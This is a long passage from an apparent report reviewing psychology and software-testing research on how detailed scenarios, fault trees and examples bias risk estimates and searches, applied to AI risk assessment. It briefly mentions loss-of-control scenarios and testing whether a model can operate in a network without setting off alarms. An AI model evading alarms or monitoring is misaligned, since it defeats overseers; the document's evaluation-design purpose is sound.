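Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found the same in 1982 for personal events. Their subjects imagined winning a contest or being arrested, and came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining also changed what people did. The researchers went to people's homes to tell them about cable television, then a new service. They only described the benefits to some residents, and had others imagine enjoying them. Nearly half of the second group later subscribed, compared with about a fifth of the first.

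The effect reverses when the event is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about a fictitious illness (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a 2012 chapter reprinting work from 1985). Some were told it had familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches and headaches, and others that it had vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, while those who tried to imagine the vague ones thought they were less likely to.

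This result matters for AI risks because some are much easier to picture than others. Almost anyone can imagine a hospital with locked computers, but few people can imagine step by step how a company would lose control of a model. An assessor who tries and fails may take the difficulty as evidence that it won't happen. A detailed scenario would help there by removing a difficulty that is unrelated to the risk itself. But the subjects were students thinking about their own health, and specialists may not react as strongly.

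Outside the laboratory, people's judgements of risk seem to follow what comes easily to mind. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters to compare causes of death. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents together, but only a fifth of the students knew that strokes killed more. Most thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed twenty times as many. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported that these judgements closely matched how often two newspapers covered each cause. They added that the influence could run either way, since people's interests also shape what newspapers print.

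Slovic and colleagues inferred that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence. Their example was recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from different organisms. In the 1970s, leading researchers raised the remote possibility that a new organism might escape and cause harm. The public praised them at first, but the most frightening scenarios then got the most publicity, and the scientists soon regretted having spoken. This one anecdote doesn't show that the public's estimate of the risk was worse than the scientists', but it is still an awkward precedent for AI companies, which routinely have to write down remote possibilities.

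Imagination can also make estimates more accurate if it comes with facts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a scenario involving the disease and estimate the risk of infection where they lived, then told them the real figure. People changed their minds more when the figure surprised them, and imagining the scenario strengthened this learning. Bulley and Schacter (2021) explain in *Risks real and imagined* that a related exercise also changed how older adults thought about their own risk. For most AI catastrophes, nobody has a true figure to give people alongside the scenario.

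### Why a list of parts looks bigger than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

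P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an assessor is judging whether an AI-assisted attack will close a certain hospital's emergency department next year. If her evidence for such an attack has a support of 2 and her evidence against it has a support of 8, she judges the probability to be 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2.

A colleague then unpacks "an attack" into attacks through fake emails, through unpatched software, and through the company that handles the hospital's billing. Each kind brings its own evidence to mind, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, for a total of 3.5. The judged probability rises to 3.5 / (3.5 + 8), or about 0.3, even though nothing about the hospital has changed.

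Unpacking works in two ways. It may remind the assessor of something she had forgotten, such as the billing company, and then 0.3 may well be closer to the truth. Or she may already have had all three kinds in mind, and the list only makes them more prominent, so 0.3 is a worse estimate. The formula gives the same result in both cases.

Unpacking the alternative may offset this effect, because Tversky and Koehler found that it lowers the judged probability. The colleague could also unpack "no attack" into possibilities such as the criminals choosing an easier target, the hospital's staff spotting the intrusion, or the AI provider closing the criminals' account. If the support for no attack rises from 8 to 14, the judged probability of an attack falls back to 3.5 / (3.5 + 14) = 0.2. Risk assessors are unlikely to do this unprompted, since their job is to describe how things go wrong.

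Support theory describes many experiments well, but not all. Under its formula, the probabilities people give to two exclusive alternatives always add up to 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that they sometimes add up to more than 1 and sometimes to less, and extended the theory to allow for this. So unpacking usually raises an estimate, but assessors can't look up the size of the increase and subtract it.

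### Experts who branched the future

Most of this evidence concerns judgements that nobody could score. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), however, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts over almost twenty years and checked them against events. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who piece together many small ones and doubt grand theories. The foxes were usually more accurate.

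Tetlock also put some of the experts through a scenario exercise, which Collins describes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. One question, asked when Quebec was considering independence, was whether Canada would break up. The experts first gave probabilities for the simple outcomes, which added up to 1, as they should. They then gave a probability to each of many branches, which combined election results, the outcome of a referendum, the state of the economy and the amount of ill feeling. The total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

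The experts then had to scale their numbers back to a total of 1, but the foxes' accuracy still fell to the level of the hedgehogs, who had hardly taken the branches seriously.

A small example shows why rescaling can fail. An expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up. Someone then splits the break-up into four branches and survival into two. She gives each break-up branch 15% and each survival branch 45%, so the two sides add up to 60% and 90%, or 150% in total. Dividing everything by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 40%, twice her original answer. Whoever drew the tree raised the estimate by giving the break-up more branches. Scenario sets for AI risks nearly always have a similar imbalance, with many branches for harm and one for a quiet year.

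In a 2006 blog post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan stressed that the exercise made people raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. He took this as proof that people can easily be too open-minded, which goes a little far. Canada did stay together, but the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, and the foxes' higher probabilities might have scored well if the vote had been slightly different. But probabilities that total 2.09 are an error whatever the result, and they came from the people who were normally the best forecasters.

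Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar who helped companies plan with scenarios, reported a more encouraging result in 1993. Business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities when they worked through several scenarios. Wider ranges help because most people's are far too narrow. Slovic and colleagues cite experiments in which people set limits that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside. Schoemaker argued that scenarios can offset this overconfidence because they seem more plausible than they are, which makes people take seriously possibilities they had ruled out.

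The two results are compatible because Schoemaker measured how wide a range people give for a quantity, while Tetlock measured the probabilities people assign to particular outcomes. Reading several scenarios first may help a team judge how bad a cyber-attack could get, but a team that needs the probability of one attack may do better to estimate it before reading them.

Scenario training can also include rules for assigning probabilities. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, some volunteers received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the programme a rare case in which training people against their biases improved their decisions, though the probability training helped more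 than the scenario training.

### Is the error real?

The conjunction experiments have had critics for decades. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that "probability" has no single everyday meaning when it refers to one woman or one year, and that people reason much better about counts. Tversky and Kahneman's own paper contains evidence for the point about counts. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second question the higher number. The share was 25% when they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, and 11% when they also asked first how many participants were over 55.

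Other critics have suggested that people misunderstand the word "and", or hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these readings by giving 56 students invented results of a tennis final and asking which results fitted statements such as "Borg will lose the first set but win the match". Nearly all the students interpreted the statements logically, yet 72% of another group had judged that statement more likely than "Borg will lose the first set".

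In 2001 Daniel Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, published joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as the referee. Hertwig had predicted that using counts and clearer phrases, such as "bank tellers who are feminists", would eliminate the error. The error persisted, though how often people made it depended on the wording and on which other statements they saw. The two sides still disagreed about what it meant.

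In 2010, the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda problem and paid people for correct answers. They found significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had, and far fewer when people could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. The effect may therefore be weaker in risk teams, which work in groups and care about the answer.

But this good news applies only to people who see the broad and narrow descriptions side by side, and an assessor normally reads one scenario at a time. Tversky and Kahneman found that in that situation, doctoral students in decision science judged Linda much as beginners did. Knowing the conjunction rule is of little use without a second description to compare. Counting is also easier for some risks than others. We can sensibly ask how many of 100 similar hospitals will suffer a particular attack, but there is no obvious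 group of 100 cases to imagine for the first serious loss of control.

### What helps, and what backfires

Telling people about the bias is not enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned some subjects about the bias towards memorable causes of death and asked them to avoid it, but the subjects could not. If one group writes the scenarios and another estimates their odds, the writers' attachment to their story no longer affects the estimates, but the estimators still read the detailed version.

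In his essay *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends treating each detail in a forecast as a burden that needs justifying. If a futurist's story has China starting an arms race, a listener should ask how the futurist knows it will be China. This is a good habit for judging how probable a story is, but a poor guide to writing test scenarios. A test scenario may include a detail because testers need something definite to build, without anyone claiming it will happen.

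Working out another outcome does help. In three experiments in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain either one hypothetical outcome of an event or two. People who explained two were less swayed by what they had explained, as long as the second outcome was plausible. It did not have to be the opposite of the first. Before anyone estimates a probability, a team that has written up the ransomware attack on a hospital could write a short account of the same gang choosing fraud instead.

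Asking for more alternatives is not always better. In a 2002 study, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten found it difficult and became *more* convinced that the actual outcome had been likely all along. They seem to have inferred from the difficulty that there were few alternatives. The experiment concerned hindsight, so applying it to forecasts takes some extrapolation, but the mechanism resembles the one in the study of the fictitious illness. Asking a team for twenty alternative pathways may therefore strengthen its belief in the first one.

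### What researchers have measured on AI

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm AI already does, as critics of AI companies often say. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate problems, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, as the imagination studies would predict, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants more.

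This is fairly strong evidence against one worry about vivid scenarios, that concern about one risk reduces concern about another. It doesn't settle the question for a risk team, because assessors have limited time, whereas a member of the public can worry about two risks at once without worrying less about either. Headlines are also much less detailed than the scenarios that assessors write.

People with settled views on AI may be harder to move. In a 2024 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI catastrophe and sceptics spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The typical estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Most of the students who changed their view of an election after a few minutes of imagining had probably spent less time thinking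 about their forecast than these participants had.

Neither project varied the amount of detail in a scenario. In a direct test, one group of forecasters would read a single sentence about an AI-related harm, and another would read about the same harm with its full causal chain. Both would estimate the probability of the harm within a year, and their answers would be scored after the year ended. With enough questions, the test would show whether the extra detail raises estimates and whether it makes them more or less accurate.

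A company can run an easier check on its own estimates. The estimators first assign a probability to a broad harm, such as any AI-assisted extortion that closes a hospital, and only then read a detailed scenario of that harm and estimate the scenario's probability. If the second estimate is higher than the first, one of them must be wrong. The estimators then have to work out whether the scenario made them aware of something they had overlooked or only seemed likely because it was well written.

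## Do people notice what a list of scenarios leaves out?

A team that has estimated the risk of each scenario on its list still has to judge how much risk lies outside the list. Teams usually do this with a catch-all category such as "all other problems". Psychologists have tested how well people estimate such categories, most famously in experiments about why a car might not start.

### A tree with missing branches

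The tests used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, and then to the causes of those causes. The engineer joins causes with an "or" if any one of them would be enough, and with an "and" if they must all occur together. A set of risk scenarios resembles the branches under an "or", since any one of them would cause harm.

Slovic and colleagues reprinted a real fault tree from 1974 that shows how radioactive waste could escape from a salt mine used to store it. The tree has branches for a meteorite or a nuclear weapon hitting the mine, a volcano erupting, and groundwater carrying the waste out after an event such as accidental drilling, but no branch for other causes.

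*Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), a chapter reprinting their 1978 paper, describes an experiment that used a fault tree for a car that would not start, delaying the trip by at least a minute. The tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each branch listed its own causes, such as lights left on, cold weather and corroded terminals for the battery. The seventh branch was "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

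Participants imagined 100 delayed trips and divided them among the branches. Of the students, 93 saw the whole tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen of them saw the whole tree, and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

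People who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "all other problems" and left the other shares unchanged. If they had forgotten the missing branches completely, they would have divided the 100 trips among the remaining branches in the old proportions. Both results can be calculated from the answers of people who saw the whole tree.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Share for "all other problems" if they forgot the gap | Share they gave | Share if they noticed the gap |
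|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (no starting, ignition or mischief) | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students (no battery, fuel or engine) | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics (no starting, ignition or mischief) | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, exactly the share expected if they had completely forgotten about ignition systems. The second group's result is perhaps even more striking, because its tree lacked the most common cause, the battery. Students who saw the whole tree attributed 26.4% of failures to the battery alone, while those who saw no battery branch attributed 22.7% to everything not on their tree, including flat batteries.

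The right-hand column shows the estimates of other people who saw the branches, not the true rate of each problem, since nobody counted real breakdowns. Those estimates may be too high, because work on support theory found that naming a cause can inflate the share people give it. The students may have overrated mischief, for example, because the tree mentioned it. But this probably doesn't explain most of a gap of more than 30 percentage points, since the missing branches included ordinary faults such as a bad spark plug.

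A second experiment by the same team also found that shortening the tree distorted how people divided the risk among causes. More worryingly, people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason.

### More entries or more detail?

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in the tree. Adding detail to the whole tree, or only to some of its branches, had small effects on people's estimates. Splitting one branch into two made the problem it covered seem more important.

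Detail mattered much more in the forecasting experiments of Tversky and Kahneman, where adding an invasion of Poland to a scenario made a diplomatic crisis seem more likely. The two results don't really conflict, because the extra detail in the car tree was only a longer list of parts that might break, with no story linking them, and people were dividing a fixed total of 100 failures. Someone comparing the items on a list may be influenced more by the number of items than by the amount of text under each.

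Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offered an explanation for the effect of splitting. They found that people's probabilities lean towards an even spread over the events listed. They suspect that people start by giving each event an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. With seven branches, an equal share is about 14%. Splitting the fuel system into two makes eight branches, so fuel problems start with two shares of eight, or 25%.

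Even the wording of a question can suggest such a list. In experiments that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, people judged the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. One wording drew attention to two possibilities, that Sunday would be the hottest day or that it would not. Another drew attention to all seven days, and people gave lower estimates. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the general effect but found it more dependent on context than expected, so assuming a correction of fixed size would be unwise.

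However, equal shares cannot fully explain the car results. With four branches left, an equal share is 25%. A student who started there and remembered the missing causes would have moved up towards 46.8%, but all three groups ended below 25%. The students must also have failed to think of some causes, or have given "all other problems" less than an equal share because they saw it as a leftover.

### Forgetting, misfiling and trust

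Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three other explanations that researchers have proposed. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes the tree leaves out. The second is ambiguity, meaning that people remember the cause but assign it to a different branch. For example, a driver who thinks of bad wiring and finds no ignition branch might count it as a battery problem. The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. To test these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also separately observed people coming up with causes, in order to isolate the effect of availability.

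The difference between these explanations matters to a risk team. If people just put causes in the wrong category, the total is still about right and only the breakdown is wrong. If they forget causes, the total is too low. If they trust the list too much, a list from an official body could do more harm than one from a colleague.

The second car experiment shows that misfiling can't be the whole explanation. People who had merely put ignition faults under another heading would have had no reason to give a lower estimate of how often cars fail to start. Forgetting fits better, and a study of professional managers also supports it. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found that managers gave too little weight to the catch-all category when branches were missing. The bias shrank when the managers had to come up with further causes themselves. Most of the causes they listed were short-term,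 though, so the exercise probably helped less with slow problems.

Asking people to think of more causes is easy, but its success doesn't prove that forgetting was the only problem. The request also makes them aware that the list is incomplete, which would reduce excessive trust in it. Fox and Clemen concluded that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully account for the bias towards listed events. Several of these mechanisms probably work together, but nobody can say how much each contributes for a list of AI risks.

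The four risks that the EU Code fixes in advance carry more authority than a diagram handed out by a psychologist, so staff who start the open search for other risks with these four in mind may feel that it is nearly finished. The students' diagram at least had a line for "all other problems". Under the Code, a company estimates the risks it has identified, so it can complete the whole procedure without estimating the risk from those it has missed.

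### Did the mechanics do better?

Writers who have used the car study disagree about how mechanics compared with lay people. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people. Heuer wrote that the effect was much greater among people who were not mechanics, in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles written for CIA analysts.

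The results may support Heuer, but with 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, no firm conclusion is possible. On the same shortened tree, the mechanics' estimates moved about a third of the way from the value expected if they had forgotten the gap to the value expected if they had noticed it, while the students' moved about 4%. The tendency to give each branch an equal share may have inflated the mechanics' result, because it would raise "all other problems" from about 10% towards 25% even if they had noticed nothing. Their estimates for the fuel system also suggest this. Mechanics with the whole tree gave it 9.6%, and those with the shortened tree gave it about 23%, when noticing the gap should have left it unchanged.

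*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) provides better evidence that knowledge helps. People who knew more about the subject still gave too little weight to the catch-all category, but they were more accurate than people who knew less. Fox and Clemen also found a weaker bias among people who knew the subject, although leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

How much this reassures us about AI risk assessors depends on the risk. A mechanic has seen many cars that would not start and can compare any fault tree with that experience. A specialist in hospital cyber-attacks has similar experience with past attacks. Loss of control has no such history, so even the best-qualified people may be closer to the students. They also can't be reminded of a cause that nobody has encountered.

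Heuer advised intelligence analysts to write down which relevant facts they lack, consider different possibilities for each, and reduce their confidence accordingly. He also suggested asking whether the lack of information is normal or is itself a sign of something. This is sound advice for gaps that an analyst can name, but an assessor who has never thought of forged patient records can't note that nobody has tested a model's skill at forging them.

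### What experts have overlooked

Real failures give some idea of the kinds of pathway that experts miss. Slovic and colleagues collected examples from engineering and public health:

- At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the core.
- The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.
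- Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and average yearly losses rose.
- Operators at Three Mile Island, another American nuclear plant, repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong with the reactor, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room.
- Accidents to coal miners were an obvious cost of burning coal, while the damage from acid rain took much longer to discover.

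Slovic and colleagues chose these cases to make a point, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often experts overlook things. They do show that an overlooked pathway can be an ordinary one. An analyst could have given each cooling system at Browns Ferry its own branch on a fault tree and still missed the fire, because it affected several branches at once. An AI company could make the same mistake if its scenario lists safeguards and monitoring as separate obstacles when both rely on the same AI model. One flaw in that model might disable both.

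Past experience can also lead people to underestimate how large an event could be. In the 1960s, the geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quoted, studied people who managed property on flood plains. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that concerned them. A company that builds its scenarios from past cyber-attacks could easily overlook larger ones in the same way.

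### When examples shape new ideas

People can fill in a catch-all category if they sense that something is missing, but to write new scenarios they have to say what it is, and a list can interfere with that in another way. In 1968, the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people learn lists of words and then gave some of them part of the list as a reminder. Those who got the reminder recalled fewer of the *remaining* words than those who didn't. Showing an assessor half of the known pathways might similarly make the other half harder to recall.

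Examples also influence what people invent. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to design things such as a bicycle rack for a car and a spill-proof coffee cup. Students who first saw a sample design produced about as many designs as the others, but repeated features of the sample, including its faults. The sample cup had a straw, and students who had seen it tended to include one even though the instructions ruled out straws. Professional engineers also copied from an example. Jansson and Smith called this "design fixation".

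Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher found the same in 1993, when they asked students to invent toys or alien creatures. The sample creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and students who saw them drew more creatures with those features. Telling students to make their ideas as different as possible from the examples didn't remove the effect. Assessors who have read the hospital scenario may therefore keep writing about hospitals even after a manager tells them to think more widely.

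Examples can also help. In 2015, Ut Na Sio, Kenneth Kotovsky and Jonathan Cagan combined the results of 43 design studies. On average, people who saw examples explored fewer kinds of solution but had more novel ideas, as if they had searched a smaller area more thoroughly. Unusual examples were more useful than common ones.

This trade-off can suit a designer, who needs only one excellent cup. A risk team needs to cover the whole range, and fewer kinds of solution would mean fewer pathways. The evidence therefore suggests showing examples when a team wants to develop a known pathway and withholding them while it looks for new ones. If a team needs an example to show what a scenario should look like, it could use one from another field, such as a dam failure. People might still copy its structure, but it would not give them a hospital setting to copy.

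### Does this apply to AI risks and AI models?

None of these experiments involved AI risk assessors, who have weeks instead of minutes to think. Working in groups may help them too, as it did with the Linda problem. But they read the same reports and often know each other, so they may all miss the same scenarios. A company also has some reason to prefer a short list, whereas the students had no incentive to overlook the ignition.

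Researchers could easily adapt the car experiment to AI risk. They could give one group of assessors a list of six pathways by which AI might disrupt hospitals, and give another group the same list with two pathways removed, an attack on a shared billing company and an AI agent that locks staff out. Both groups would divide the expected harm among the listed pathways and "all other pathways". A third group would see no list and write its own. Comparing the first two groups would show how much assessors notice that pathways are missing, and the third would show whether seeing the shorter list stops people from thinking of the missing two.

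Companies can also ask a language model to write scenarios. A model can produce hundreds without getting tired, but they may not differ enough. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative than those of writers who worked alone, but the stories were also more alike. Similarly, a team using a model could find that each scenario looks better while the set as a whole becomes narrower.

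Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested fixation itself in the same year. Sixty people sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example, some of them with the help of an AI image generator. Those who used the generator stuck more closely to the example and had fewer and less varied ideas. This may be partly because people based their prompts on what they had already seen, and the generator returned more of it. Today's far more capable models would not necessarily solve this problem, because the narrowing can begin with the request. If an assessor pastes in the hospital scenario and asks for twenty more like it, a model that follows instructions well will write twenty similar scenarios.

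## Do prepared scenarios help or hinder people searching for faults?

People can search more narrowly without finding less, so the experiments on lists and examples don't settle whether guidance does harm. Software researchers can measure the effect of guidance more directly by giving groups different kinds of guidance, having them search a document or program with known faults, and counting what each group finds.

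In this research, a "scenario" usually means a procedure for searching for faults, not a story about harm. It is close to what a tester would produce from a risk scenario. From the hospital extortion case, for instance, a tester might write a procedure for checking whether a model can work inside a network without setting off alarms.

### Three ways to read a document

The best-known experiment is Porter, Votta and Basili's *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995). They asked 48 graduate students, in teams of three, to look for faults in two documents that set out what a piece of software should do. One described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam plant, and the other a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, such as missing functions and contradictory statements. Nobody had planted these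 faults.

Each student read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to combine its findings. All the teams had a general list of fault types, and some had nothing else. Others also had a checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each member had a different scenario, a detailed procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data, incorrect functions, or missing or ambiguous functions.

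*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta, 1998) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table gives the average share of known faults that teams found in each experiment.

| Readers | Document | Unaided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students | Cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
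| Professionals | Water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals | Cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Teams with scenarios did best in every row, although each figure for the professionals is an average of only two teams. The checklist, which was standard practice in industry, did not help.

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reports that student teams with scenarios found more of the faults that their scenarios targeted, and about as many of the other faults as the other teams. Looking for one kind of fault, such as inconsistent data, did not seem to make them more likely to overlook another, such as a missing function. One possible reason is that following a procedure makes people read closely, so they notice other things too.

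This is the most direct evidence that detailed guidance does not necessarily narrow what people find. But with so few teams, a modest drop in how many of the other faults they found could have gone undetected. Porter and Votta also estimated that their scenarios addressed fewer than half of the known faults, so even a team that followed them perfectly would have relied on general alertness to find the rest.

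The team meetings produced no net gain. The professionals first noticed about 5% of the faults in the meetings, but the teams left off their final lists about 7% that a member had found alone. The finder may have forgotten the fault or been talked out of it. A risk team could avoid this loss by keeping each member's own list of scenarios as well as the group's agreed list.

### What other researchers found

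Researchers elsewhere had trouble repeating the result. In 1997 Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, gave the same documents to 30 students in Bari and found no evidence that scenarios helped. According to Regnell and colleagues, the scenarios did not help students find even the faults they targeted. A study in Linköping with 24 students also found no advantage over checklists. In a third study, with 50 students at Strathclyde, scenarios beat checklists on the cruise control document but not on the water level document.

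In 1999, Hayes combined these studies with the two by Porter's team and found that the effects varied too much to treat as a single effect. One suggested explanation was that the American readers knew the documents' formal notation better. Another was that cruise control was more common in American cars, but this fits poorly with the finding that the Scottish students at Strathclyde benefited from scenarios only on the cruise control document.

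The difference in results may also come from who ran the studies. The method's inventors ran both of the studies that found a clear advantage, and outsiders ran the other three. The inventors may have trained people better, or influenced the results without meaning to. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined experiments on a related method, in which each reader takes the viewpoint of a user, a designer or a tester, and found strong signs of researcher bias. Teams that used this method did better than unaided teams on requirements documents, but worse than teams with checklists.

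Experiments on that related method also suggest that guidance is most useful to people who don't yet have a way of searching. In a study of 66 students in Maryland, readers with little or moderate experience found more faults when they had a viewpoint to follow, but very experienced readers did not. At NASA, having a viewpoint helped individual professionals find more faults in documents about a cash machine and a parking garage, but not in the kind of document they worked with every day. Guidance might therefore help nearly everyone search for novel AI risks, but the people writing it would have no experience of those risks either.

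### More instructions, or different ones?

In 1997 Sørumgård, a researcher in Trondheim, tested whether more detailed instructions work better. He gave some of 48 students the usual guidance for reading from a viewpoint, and gave others a version that explained in more detail how to apply it. The second group took more time, reported fewer potential faults, and did not find a larger share of the real ones.

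In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) had 43 graduate students read from assigned viewpoints. Some had a scenario that guided them actively, and others had a short checklist for the same viewpoint. The two groups did equally well, and the students preferred the checklists. A scenario may therefore help mainly by giving a person one thing to be responsible for, which takes a sentence or two. In the hospital case, a company might get most of the benefit by telling one tester to work on deception and another on staying hidden, without writing out every step.

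Dividing the work this way only broadens the search if people with different tasks find different things. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students in Lund, who read as users, designers or testers. Fifteen of them, five in each role, read the parking garage document, and together they found 24 of its 30 known faults. Ten of these were found by all three roles, and only three were found by just one role. The differences between the roles were not statistically significant.

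The researchers concluded that several viewpoints may be no better than one, and ran a simulation to show that their test could have detected fairly small differences. But the simulation assumed ten readers in each role for each document, when there were only five, and even with ten the test reliably detected only large differences. If designers had a 40% chance of finding a "designer" fault and everyone else had a 20% chance, the test could easily have missed the difference. The students also had very little industrial experience, so those assigned different roles probably differed less than a biologist and a fraud investigator would when testing an AI model.

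### Estimating what nobody found

Overlap between searchers can also help estimate how many faults they all missed. The assessors in the earlier example knew of the 65 faults they had found, but not that the true total was 100. Software researchers estimate the total with a method that ecologists use to count animals. The less the findings of two independent groups overlap, the more faults probably remain. In the simplest version, the estimated total is the first group's count times the second's, divided by the number that both found.

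In the parking garage document, readers in the user role found 19 faults and readers in the tester role found 18, including 13 that both groups found. The estimated total is 19 × 18 / 13, or about 26. Together the two groups found 24, so by this estimate two faults remained. The researchers knew of 30, so at least six actually remained.

The estimate is predictably too low because the formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, when some are hard for everybody. Two red teams (people who deliberately attack an AI model to expose harmful behaviour) could compare their findings in the same way, as long as they work separately and someone decides which findings count as the same. The result would be better evidence than a team's feeling that its list is complete. But if both teams had read the same scenarios beforehand, their findings would overlap more, which would lower the estimate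 further.

### Scripted and exploratory testing

Other experiments had people test working software. In scripted testing, the tester prepares test cases in advance, each with inputs, steps and an expected result. In exploratory testing, the tester designs each test on the spot, based on what the last one revealed. Scripted testing is like a model evaluation with a fixed list of tasks, while exploratory testing is like the open-ended testing that the EU Code also requires.

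In 2007, Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius made the first controlled comparison of testing with and without prepared test cases. They asked 79 master's students to test a text editor that contained both real and planted defects. Each student wrote test cases for one set of features, with no time limit, and followed them in a 90-minute session. In another 90-minute session, the student explored a different set of features without test cases. The students found about seven defects on average when they explored and a little over six when they followed test cases, which was not a significant difference. They also found similar kinds of defect with both methods, equally severe and equally hard to detect.

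Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and removed the time limit on the sessions. Exploratory testing again found as many defects as scripted testing, but it took less work because nobody had to write test cases. In both experiments, the scripted testers made more false reports, such as duplicates and defects that did not exist.

In 2015 Wasif Afzal and colleagues reported a much larger difference from four experiments with 24 practitioners and 46 students. In 90 minutes, the exploratory testers found 292 defects, about 8.3 each, while an equal number of scripted testers found 64, about 1.8 each. The exploratory testers also found more defects across types and levels of difficulty and severity.

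The results differ mainly because of when people wrote the test cases. Itkonen's students wrote theirs before the session started. Afzal's scripted testers wrote theirs during the 90 minutes, so they had much less time to test. Itkonen and Mäntylä had already suggested that time pressure hurts scripted testing more than exploratory testing. The experiments suggest that testers with test cases find about as many faults as testers exploring freely if preparation time isn't counted, and far fewer if it is.

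A company that tests AI models also has to pay to prepare a script, but it can reuse the script on each new model. Reuse lowers the cost per use and makes results comparable across models. These are good reasons to have scripts, but they are separate from the goal of finding faults that nobody expected.

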